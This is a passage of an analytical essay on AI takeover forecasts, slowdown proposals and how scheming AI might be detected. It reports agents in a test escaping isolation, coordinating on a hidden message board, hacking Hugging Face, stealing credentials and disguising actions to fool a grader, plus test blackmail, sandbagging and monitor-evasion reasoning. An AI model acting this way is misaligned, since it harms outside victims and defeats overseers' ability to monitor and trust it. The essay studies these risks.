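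The writers estimate about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), and a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt it. Kokotajlo thinks that loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. If the two risks are comparable and the race carries a 50% risk, adopting the plan would cut the danger by 35 percentage points. Multiplying that by the chance of adoption gives an expected reduction of about two to seven points. The plan may still be worth pursuing if no other proposal does better.

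### Objections to Plan A

The most common doubt is whether governments would act. Axios lists a gridlocked Congress, an administration that has only recently accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China as obstacles. Kokotajlo accepts that the plan's audience is "probably not going to listen" but thinks it is still good to recommend what would be best.

Recent events partly support this doubt. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents did things their developers hadn't intended, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slowing the training of new models. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In *AI 2027*, it takes a leaked memo about a scheming model and public fury to produce even a 6–4 vote. In the early-2026 scenario, four deaths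 lead to tests and funding but no pause. Plan A asks two governments to accept a much larger sacrifice, possibly without such an event.

The objection is a problem for any early slowdown, because evidence strong enough to force governments to act may arrive only when the dangerous system exists, and acting then may be too late. Christiano's proposal is easier to accept than Plan A because it puts the means to stop before a ten-year delay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes a similar position in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He thinks the case for "building the brakes" is quite strong, and that a wiser civilisation would restrain AI capabilities a good deal. He is less sure that restraint is feasible or desirable in practice, especially between countries. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic.

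Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks coordination is easier than it looks because so few people are involved. In Reed's summary of an interview with him, he says that fewer than ten people could slow AI down if they agreed to, including the heads of the AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries. He adds that none of the company heads want to hear this argument. Asked when governments should slow the race, he answers that they should have done so already and that the useful time to do it is now.

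Other critics think Plan A doesn't go far enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict both the scale of AI training and dangerous research. Existing safe applications would stay available, and the halt would last until development could continue without the risk of catastrophe. Under such a halt, nobody would have to control a world full of expert-level AIs.

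In a working paper from October 2026, more than two dozen researchers propose enforcing a pause through hardware. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People could keep using today's AI, but a government that changed its mind couldn't resume training at full speed with the new chips. The proposal relies on a few companies dominating the supply chain. Some readers of Plan A would go further and destroy a large share of existing chips, and one participant in that discussion guessed that heavy restrictions on the chip supply might gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

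Kokotajlo and his co-authors considered a complete and permanent pause, which they call Plan S, and rejected it. They expect it to collapse within years or decades and the race to restart, possibly in a worse political climate. The longer the pause lasted, the greater the chance that a covert project would build superintelligence. Their own plan faces the same two dangers for ten years, but it gives countries a reason to stay because they get most of the economic benefits of AI while they wait. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the plan, asks its critics whether their own proposals would lead to an outcome as good.

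The plan's dates may be its weakest point. It schedules the agreement for 2029 because its writers expected superintelligence in 2030. In *AI #194*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Kokotajlo's baseline had moved to an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks people have revised their forecasts too far in response to the latest data, and warns against treating such predictions as assurances. But if Kokotajlo's new baseline is right, the American and Chinese governments would have to reach their agreement at least one year, and probably two, earlier than planned.

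## The case that the window will not look like this

Plans for an early slowdown and plans for a late one both assume that AI research will speed up so much that a few months decide the outcome, and that the evidence of misalignment will come as one discovery about one very capable system. Sceptics doubt both assumptions. AI may speed up research far less, and warnings may come early and often, in systems too weak to do much harm. The two doubts are separate, because research could move as fast as it does in *AI 2027* and still produce plenty of early warnings.

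### The pace so far

In *AI 2027*, the progress multiplier climbs from 1.5 in early 2026 to 50 in September 2027. According to the AI Futures Project's follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The 65% is an average of very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The top American companies were zero to two months apart, instead of three to nine as in the scenario.

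The result also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gives 58–66%. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to 70–90%. The increase doesn't by itself show that AI progress had sped up, because the group had also stopped counting its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and its computing predictions for late 2025. It said its biggest error was on public concern about AI, though it wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey to measure that concern. China also hadn't merged its AI projects into one national effort, which it does in mid-2026 in the story.

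The response window would still be short at a moderately slower pace. The group calculated that at 65% of the scenario's speed, the rise from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The second estimate is two years instead of the scenario's one, so a three-month response window would become six months if it stretched in proportion.

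The good marks also cover the easier part of the forecast. For 2025 and 2026 the writers mostly extended existing trends, and they warned that their uncertainty grows substantially in 2027, when AI starts to change the speed of AI research. A sceptic can therefore accept the marks for 2025 and still reject the forecast for September 2027.

### Why the forecasts keep moving

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times, in both directions.

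| Published | When AI automates coding |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | March 2027 in the story, though Eli Lifland's own median was 2030 |
| July 2025 | the model's median moves 1.5 years later |
| end of 2025 | early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034 |
| early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median is 2029, Lifland's the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | mid-2027 if progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, early 2028 at 60% |

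The rows don't all describe quite the same milestone. The 2025 story used a "superhuman coder", while the later forecasts use a slightly weaker "automated coder", which arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. When the dates moved later at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in *AI 2027*, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, and by November Kokotajlo's baseline was back to an intelligence explosion in 2027.

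One critic, the forecasting group FutureSearch (2025), had co-written the timelines forecast. It had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. It later quoted an interview in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained what was holding coding agents back: "Actually making it work."

The writers have also corrected mistakes. Their original graph of *time horizons*, the lengths of coding tasks that AIs can complete reliably, showed a curve that their model hadn't produced. The error made the forecast look worse on this measure than it was. Progress in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the speed predicted by the wrong curve, but 1.04 times the speed predicted by a typical run of the model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

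The more serious mistake, which the AI Futures Project concedes, was overestimating how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. The group published *AI 2027* before METR released the results of a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The group thought that by late 2025 the speedup had only reached the level it had assumed for the start of the scenario.

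This number still matters a great deal, and nobody knows it well. The simplest of the group's newer forecasts starts from the current *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo puts it at 2x and assumes that the gain (the uplift minus one) doubles every five months until the uplift reaches 20x and coding is fully automated. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive around May 2028, counting from August 2026.

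If the current uplift is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the gain would have to grow 475-fold and the date would move to 2030. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 reported an average uplift of 4x. The group expects such surveys to overestimate the effect, but argues that the trend is still informative if the bias stays constant.

Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. That is mildly reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have leaned towards confirming their existing views. Their disagreements also rest partly on intuition. In the AI Futures Project's comparison of their views, one forecaster attributes the largest remaining gap between his dates and Kokotajlo's to a "pure vibes-level difference" about how far progress in coding agents will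 carry.

The August model now includes the time a company needs to train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs, and so very short response windows, less likely. Since that update, the forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay that governments or the companies themselves might cause.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

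The deeper question about pace is whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. Diminishing returns work against the loop. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

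The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output changes when an input changes by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities along the loop gives the strength of the whole loop. In the simplest version of the model, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

(effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones) + (effect of AI capability on finding new ones × effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

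Progress keeps getting faster if the value is above 1, even when the number of researchers and chips stays the same, but it fades if the value is below 1 unless companies keep adding more of both.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one score. They calculate that the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each extra point on the index raises AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, or about three-fifths of that threshold.

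*AI 2027* has the multiplier rise from 1.5 to 50 in about 20 months. The AI Futures Project put the index's growth in August 2026 at 15 points a year. At that rate, the same rise would take about 20 months (25 points) if productivity grows by 15% per point, but about two years and nine months (41 points) if it grows by 9%. Both estimates treat the productivity that engineers report as the speed of all algorithmic research, so they probably overstate how much AI speeds up that research.

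A high multiplier also isn't enough to produce a short window. If discoveries get harder as fast as the AI's help improves, the AI may be doing most of the work while overall progress stays at about today's pace, and people who find a misaligned system would have years to respond. This is the sceptics' best argument about speed, because they can accept that AI could become very useful in research and still deny that a decade of progress would happen in three months.

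The evidence for it is thin. METR (2026) published a note by two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but find none overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid one. The 9% figure also seems to be rising. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, that measures whether each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. It warns that a company can pass the critical value before anyone sees faster progress, and that progress can be fast for other reasons while the number is still below that value.

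### Bottlenecks, and signs that they are giving way

The feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research could weaken wherever AI can't replace something scarce. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs. Data could also run short, as could people with the judgment to choose what to study. Slow adoption and physical limits such as electricity supply could cause further delay.

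Steve Newman, another critic of *AI 2027*, applies Amdahl's law to the scenario's later research-speed multipliers. The law holds that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the remaining parts take most of the time. For research to go 50 times faster, no more than 2% of the original work can still run at its old speed. Anthropic already has a small version of this problem. Its AI model, Claude, writes about 80% of the company's code, but people still review it, and that review is now the bottleneck (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, 2026).

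AI's research contributions may also be easier to make than they look. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, start from the view that AI agents working alone have so far picked only low-hanging fruit. They compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot picking apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the orchard's owner can infer little from a fast start about how long the rest of the harvest will take.

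Anthropic's own measurements are mixed. The company has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, but it estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings, so the size of the change is uncertain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves to using agents that write entire files. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in its trends. Anthropic places itself on a middle path where AI multiplies what a company can do while people still decide the direction.

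Other evidence supports the faster view. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have an even chance of completing some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, where the tasks need few new ideas and a program can check them easily. At 90% reliability, the predicted task length falls to hours or days. These limits matter for a response window because safety research consists largely of work that is hard to check.

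Judgment about what to study may not stay scarce either. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which the AI Futures Project cites, suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at choosing promising research directions, at least on tasks with verifiable answers. In *AI 2027*, this ability raises the multiplier from 4 to 25 within five months.

Forecasters as a group have erred in both directions. In a survey of predictions for 2025, which Epoch AI describes as tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview", respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated revenue, predicting only about half of what the leading AI companies earned.

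### Warnings in weak systems

In *AI 2027*, the first model to scheme against its developer is better at AI research than any person. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an anonymous essay from February 2026, argues that the alignment problems arrived 12 to 18 months ahead of the story, in much weaker systems. In controlled experiments, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84–96% of runs. Tests of the later Claude Opus 4.6 found possible sandbagging on dangerous biology and a measurable difference in behaviour when the model believed nobody was watching. Yet Opus 4.6 was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, and none of 16 Anthropic evaluators thought it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

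The essay overstates how closely this resembles Agent-4. Most of its examples come from tests that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour. The rising sabotage scores it cites measure how well a model can sabotage a task, not how often it would. A system that loses track of its work within an hour can't carry out a plot over months. But the examples show that researchers can see deceptive behaviour in systems that are still easy to study and switch off, and the incidents of 2026 have since added warnings from outside the laboratory.

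The public may also see such systems sooner than in the story, where OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. If outsiders can test a model soon after its developer does, they are more likely to notice its faults, and the case for misalignment would not depend on a single memo.

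*AI 2027* itself includes early warnings. Agent-1 tells researchers what they want to hear and, in a few staged tests, hides evidence that it has failed. Before its honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes invents data. The faults become rarer as OpenBrain corrects them, but nobody can tell whether the model has become more honest or better at lying. The AI Futures Project also predicted that by 2025 deployed chatbots would no longer misbehave as spectacularly as some had in 2023 and 2024. It now lists a possible counterexample, the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly prompted it.

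The sceptics therefore accept the scenario's assumption that weak systems will misbehave, but disagree about what developers will learn from it. If fixes that work on weak models still work on stronger ones, the response window has been open since at least 2025, and many small warnings give people years of practice that may prevent the crisis altogether. If training only teaches models to hide their faults, the small warnings stop, developers grow confident just before the dangerous system arrives, and the window reopens much later with a system that is far harder to correct.

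### Futures without a suspect system

Other scenarios change the starting conditions. Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings, based on whether AI-automated research brings rapid growth in capabilities or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones develop advanced AI. The two endings of *AI 2027* differ in how a committee votes, but both have the same rapid growth and single front-runner.

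In "Plateau", one of the five, companies run out of high-quality data, and AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them. A leading company makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending, the result disappoints, investors leave and people have time to adapt to useful but limited tools. AI never becomes far more capable than its developers, so this ending doesn't require an emergency committee.

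In the second ending, the attempt succeeds, and four months later a rival publishes a similar model that anyone can download. By December 2027 a research collective has removed its safeguards, and criminals use the altered copies to attack companies and local governments. The danger comes from people misusing AI, and no developer can remove it by slowing down, because the copies have already spread. Governments that respond have to ban the publication of later models and strengthen their defences against the current ones.

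To build this set of scenarios, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could affect important decisions and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up research at least threefold and whether a method exists for aligning systems that people can no longer judge. These questions give 512 combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

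The researchers treat alignment as a minor concern in scenarios where AI hasn't automated research, although the early misbehaviour of weak models suggests that it could matter sooner. They also left out the possibility that powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because harmful cases were more useful to policymakers. Readers therefore can't treat the ten endings as equally likely, or take the share that turn out badly as the probability of a bad outcome.

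The set is also harder to score because it isn't presented as a prediction, though parts of it can still be compared with events. In "Plateau", progress has levelled off by late 2026, whereas the AI Futures Project estimated in August 2026 that Epoch's index was still rising by 15 points a year.

### What a detailed story can support

The probability of a detailed story falls quickly with its length. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has about an 11% chance of happening in full. At 90% per step, the chance is about 35%, and *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps.

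Readers tend to find a detailed story more likely than a plainer one that includes it, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. A whistleblower, a newspaper article and a 6–4 vote are easier to imagine than "evidence appears and leaders disagree", though the plainer statement must be at least as probable. A vivid scenario can also make readers look for the wrong thing, such as a single damning memo, when the evidence may be scattered across many small failures.

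But the low probability of an exact sequence doesn't make the general situation unlikely. A response window of a few months needs perhaps five things to happen. AI has to automate most AI research, progress has to accelerate, training has to leave the leading system misaligned, evidence has to appear while people can still act, and a rival has to be close behind. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, there would be a 33% chance of all five happening. The 80% is only illustrative, and the steps aren't independent, since a close rival makes both fast progress and careless training more likely. The arguments about pace mainly lower the chance that progress accelerates, while those about early warnings lower the chance that the leading system ends up misaligned or raise the chance that evidence appears in time.

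*AI 2027* acknowledges that its exact story will be wrong, and compares the task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It defends the attempt because a concrete story exposes gaps in the forecasters' own thinking and gives others predictions to score later. Gradings of its predictions for 2025 showed that the forecasters had overestimated both the speedup from AI tools and the leading company's advantage. A general claim that AI would advance quickly would not have revealed these errors. The forecasters then used the measured pace to correct their dates, which put the arrival of an automated coder in mid-2027 or early 2028.

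Scoring is less useful for the events that matter most here, the discovery of Agent-4's scheming and the committee's vote. Nobody can grade those until something similar happens, and a correct forecast of 2025 revenue is no evidence about either. The AI Futures Project also grades its own work, although it publishes its predictions for others to check. It has offered prizes for rival scenarios. A sceptic who wrote one, with dates for the early warnings and for when progress slows, would provide a second forecast to score.

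## Would the evidence come in time, and would it convince?

Whether warnings come early or late, somebody has to notice them and persuade others that they matter. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's safety team builds its case against Agent-4 in about a month, and a committee then splits over it. Nobody has yet caught a real system like Agent-4. But in July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into another company's servers. The incident gives some idea of how long people take to notice what an AI has done, and how much they can then learn about why it did it.

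### What the scenario assumes about evidence

In the story, a weaker AI, Agent-3, catches a stronger one, Agent-4, because people can no longer keep up. By April 2027, people need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's internal language, so it relies on odd test results and never understands the plot.

The evidence is circumstantial. The AI Futures Project writes that there is "no smoking gun", and that each anomaly alone could be one of the unexplained quirks researchers see in AI systems all the time. Only the combination suggests that Agent-4 is working against the company.

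The scenario also assumes that people can't read the system's reasoning. In the story, OpenBrain replaces written reasoning with "neuralese" in March 2027, so a model passes long lists of numbers back to itself instead of words. The lists could carry over 1,000 times more information, which gives a company in a race a strong reason to adopt neuralese. When the AI Futures Project wrote the scenario, it knew of no leading company that had done so, and it guessed that the benefits would outweigh the costs by about April 2027. It also described two other ways the reasoning could become unreadable. Models might learn to think in efficient artificial languages, or companies might train the English reasoning to look nice until it no longer reveals anything. The project concedes that the story "would be importantly different and more optimistic" if the reasoning were readable.

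### How far an alarm should change someone's mind

An example with invented figures shows how circumstantial evidence can change a belief. A committee member believes there is a 20% chance that the leading system is scheming. A detector goes off 90% of the time if a system is scheming and 30% of the time if it isn't. Out of 100 such systems, it would go off for 18 of the 20 schemers and 24 of the other 80. Only 18 of the 42 alarms would be real, so one alarm should raise the member's estimate to about 43%.

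The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if scheming ÷ chance of an alarm if not)

A 20% probability that a model is scheming means odds of 0.25. The detector is three times as likely to go off for a schemer as for a non-schemer, so one alarm raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 43%. An alarm from a second, independent detector with the same error rates would raise the odds to 2.25, a probability of 69%.

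But two detectors may respond to the same cause. Both might react to any model that thinks a lot about deception, as a model doing safety research must. Suppose that once the first detector has gone off, the second goes off 95% of the time for a schemer and 85% of the time for an innocent system. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of scheming by only 1.12, and the member's belief rises from 43% to 46%.

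The next table repeats the calculation for a member who starts out doubtful and one who starts out worried.

| Belief before any alarm | After one alarm | After two alarms with a shared cause | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 15% | 32% |
| 20% | 43% | 46% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 77% | 90% |

So three people who reason correctly from the same two independent alarms can end up at 32%, 69% and 90%, because they began with different views of how often training produces schemers. They may also disagree about the detector. Its 30% false-alarm rate is the hardest figure to measure, since that requires systems known not to be scheming. And the doubtful member may think the two alarms share a cause and stop at 15%.

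The members must also weigh how bad each mistake would be. In a simple model, a member should vote to stop if the probability of scheming times the harm of missing a schemer is greater than the probability of no scheming times the harm of a needless stop. At a 43% probability of scheming, that means voting to stop if missing a schemer would be more than about a third worse than stopping needlessly. At 14%, it would have to be more than six times as bad. A member who expects a needless stop to hand the future to China may not think missing a schemer would be that much worse.

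In *AI 2027*, the two main warning signs look fairly independent. Thinking about deception for legitimate reasons might set off the detectors that read Agent-4's internal activity, but it wouldn't explain why copies of Agent-4 do better on safety tasks when noise is added to them. The 6–4 vote could still reflect an honest disagreement about starting beliefs and the downsides of each choice.

### How long it took to notice

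The agents in the 2026 case were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. About 95% of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published the same day, presents the findings of two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

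| Date in 2026 | What happened or came to light | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | an agent leaves the first note on an improvised message board | OpenAI's investigators, afterwards |
| about 26 May | agents use the board and reach the internet without permission | an internal OpenAI team, at the time |
| 27 June | agents scan OpenAI's internal research network | a security tool; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
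| 4–5 July | agents overload a shared software service and have taken administrator control of it | a monitoring alert, then OpenAI's incident responders |
| 11–13 July | agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announces the break-in on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | agents misuse internal accounts and hold stolen Hugging Face credentials | a security tool, then OpenAI's responders, who connect the agents to the break-in |

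OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents nine days after it began. By then, about eight weeks had passed since one of its teams first saw agents using the board, and 69 days since the first note. If AI had been speeding up algorithmic research tenfold, as it does in the scenario's June 2027, those eight weeks would have brought about 18 months of progress at the ordinary pace.

The agents were easy to spot, but staff were slow to understand what their activity meant. It was heavy enough to knock out a shared service, and by 27 June responders had worked out that agents in the ExploitGym test were using that service as a message board. The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise the board's significance in early July, when staff repaired the service, blocked the known way in and let the tests resume. A day later the agents were on the internet again by another route. Axios'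 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an account of signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Once investigators compared notes, they could be nearly certain who was responsible. OpenAI found credentials among the agents' files that Hugging Face had already replaced after the theft. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI (2026) told the public the next day. The two sets of records were independent, and Hugging Face's existed only because the agents had attacked an outsider. If a system schemes only inside its own company, there is no outside victim whose records could confirm the suspicion.

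### Unauthorised action and hostile goals

The evidence about what OpenAI's agents did is strong. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents in its transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.

The evidence about why the agents did it is weaker, although both investigations point to cheating on the test. OpenAI describes agents looking for the solutions online. METR thinks most had a different motive, because they had already found a way to work out the answers. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had reached each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for information that would help them fool it. Many had tasks that nobody could solve properly. Of the 898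 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which describes conduct, not hostility. But METR also found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it as unethical and outside their task. They expected the research into cheating to be useful, and they tended to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

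This is misalignment with some adversarial features, because the agents knew they were breaking the rules and tried to deceive a grader. But it doesn't show that they had a lasting aim opposed to OpenAI's. In every case METR saw where agents reasoned about falsifying their own records, the purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Agent-4, by contrast, deceives its developers to control what they build next.

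It is unclear how reassuring that distinction is, because the agents were falsifying the same records that people would read. In at least 96 of METR's transcripts, about 7%, the agent disguised some of its actions as something else. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could have missed subtler ones. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, thought the agents could easily have hidden from people if they had been trying to, and wasn't sure that the next group would give such a clear warning. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to finish its task and hiding information had become useful for that.

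METR's investigation could not settle this disagreement because it did not cover three questions that a committee would want answered: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI partly answers the last question. Training sometimes rewarded agents that had succeeded by cheating or by getting around limits on their environment, and both habits became more common during the training runs behind the main model.

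METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own findings, according to The Decoder. METR says Anthropic has reported similar cases of agents escaping their isolated test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Such a record could make people more suspicious of AI systems in general, but it could also make a schemer harder to identify. If ordinary score-chasing produces deception and secret coordination, innocent systems will set off alarms more often. If the false-alarm rate in the earlier example were 60% instead of 30%, one alarm would raise a 20% belief only to 27%.

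### What readable reasoning adds

METR and OpenAI could learn something about the agents' motives because the agents reasoned in text. Before the incident, OpenAI had mostly monitored the chains of thought of models its staff used for coding, and paid less attention to research tests such as ExploitGym. It has since widened the monitoring. It claims that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

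That claim comes from a company testing its monitor on a case it had already studied, so the monitor may do worse on a new one. A day's notice is also much less than the two weeks that the network alert of 27 June gave. But an agent may write down that it is breaking the rules, whereas a network scan has many possible explanations. If readable reasoning let investigators dismiss enough innocent alarms to cut the false-alarm rate from 30% to 10%, a single alarm would raise belief from 20% to 69%, as much as two independent alarms would without that reasoning.

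Readable evidence helps only if somebody reads it. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from millions of training and test runs, it found that cheating had increased before the July test. It admits that hindsight improved its searches for this kind of behaviour.

Agents may also stop reasoning so openly. METR found that agents researched at length how to falsify the record of their actions but not how to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would see both. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR isn't sure of the cause, but suspects that the agents had not learned to expect their chains of thought to be graded, because OpenAI tries not to train on them. Later models might learn to expect this, especially if companies start punishing what they read in the chains of thought.

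Even text can be hard to follow. METR sometimes couldn't tell what a passage of reasoning meant, and many of the agents' messages were nearly unintelligible without context. Most transcripts were also extremely long, so METR had AI agents do much of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

This is the closest the case comes to the scenario's idea of one AI investigating another, and it worked only in part. The AI reviewers let three people study in days what would otherwise have been out of reach. But they made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. One reviewer examined an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies by the reviewers,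 but doubts that it would have caught any.

A committee inside the company would see more of the evidence than the public would. METR's private report to OpenAI included over 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 and could remove any other nonpublic information. METR says it stands by its conclusions and has said so wherever OpenAI withheld something important to them. It also admits that, in drafting, it considered the risk that companies might not invite outside investigators again. Critics in an online discussion objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for legally required investigations instead. If a company's leaders wanted to ignore such evidence, outsiders would have trouble showing that it was strong.

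### When a system knows that it is being tested

Agent-4 recognises its tests and behaves well in them. OpenAI's agents also knew they were being tested, but this made them behave worse. Some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and so expected the scorer to check their methods. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had worked out. Instead, they spent days trying to fool a nonexistent checker. A test like this measures how a system behaves under the checks it expects, and the researchers may not know what those are.

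Test results also depend on the setting. OpenAI ran ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, it found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. One committee member could argue that the danger arose only in a stripped-down test, and another that the model turned to hacking as soon as its instructions were reduced. The result supports both arguments. It is reassuring about the product, but it doesn't show whether the instructions removed the tendency or just told the model what to avoid in that setting.

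Training away the bad behaviour makes a developer's tests even harder to interpret. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours summarised Christiano's view that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Suppose the committee in the invented example is 69% confident that the system is scheming after two independent alarms. The company then retrains the system, and one of the detectors raises no alarm. That would happen only 10% of the time with an ordinary schemer, against 70% with an innocent system, so the committee might lower its estimate to 24%. But if retraining has taught a schemer to avoid detection as often as an innocent system does, the lack of an alarm is no evidence either way. The estimate should then stay at 69%, apart from any chance that retraining did remove the scheming. In the race ending of *AI 2027*,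 the warning signs go away after OpenBrain retrains Agent-4, and the committee becomes more confident.

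## Who decides to stop, and how quickly

In *AI 2027*, about a month passes between the safety team's memo and the committee's vote on Agent-4, and neither Congress nor a court is involved. In the real world, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training or testing in 2026 after AI systems misbehaved, in some cases within days. Nobody outside the companies ordered them to.

### Who could order a stop

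People inside a company can act fastest. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a new rule for acting quickly. Detectors scan a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm was false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

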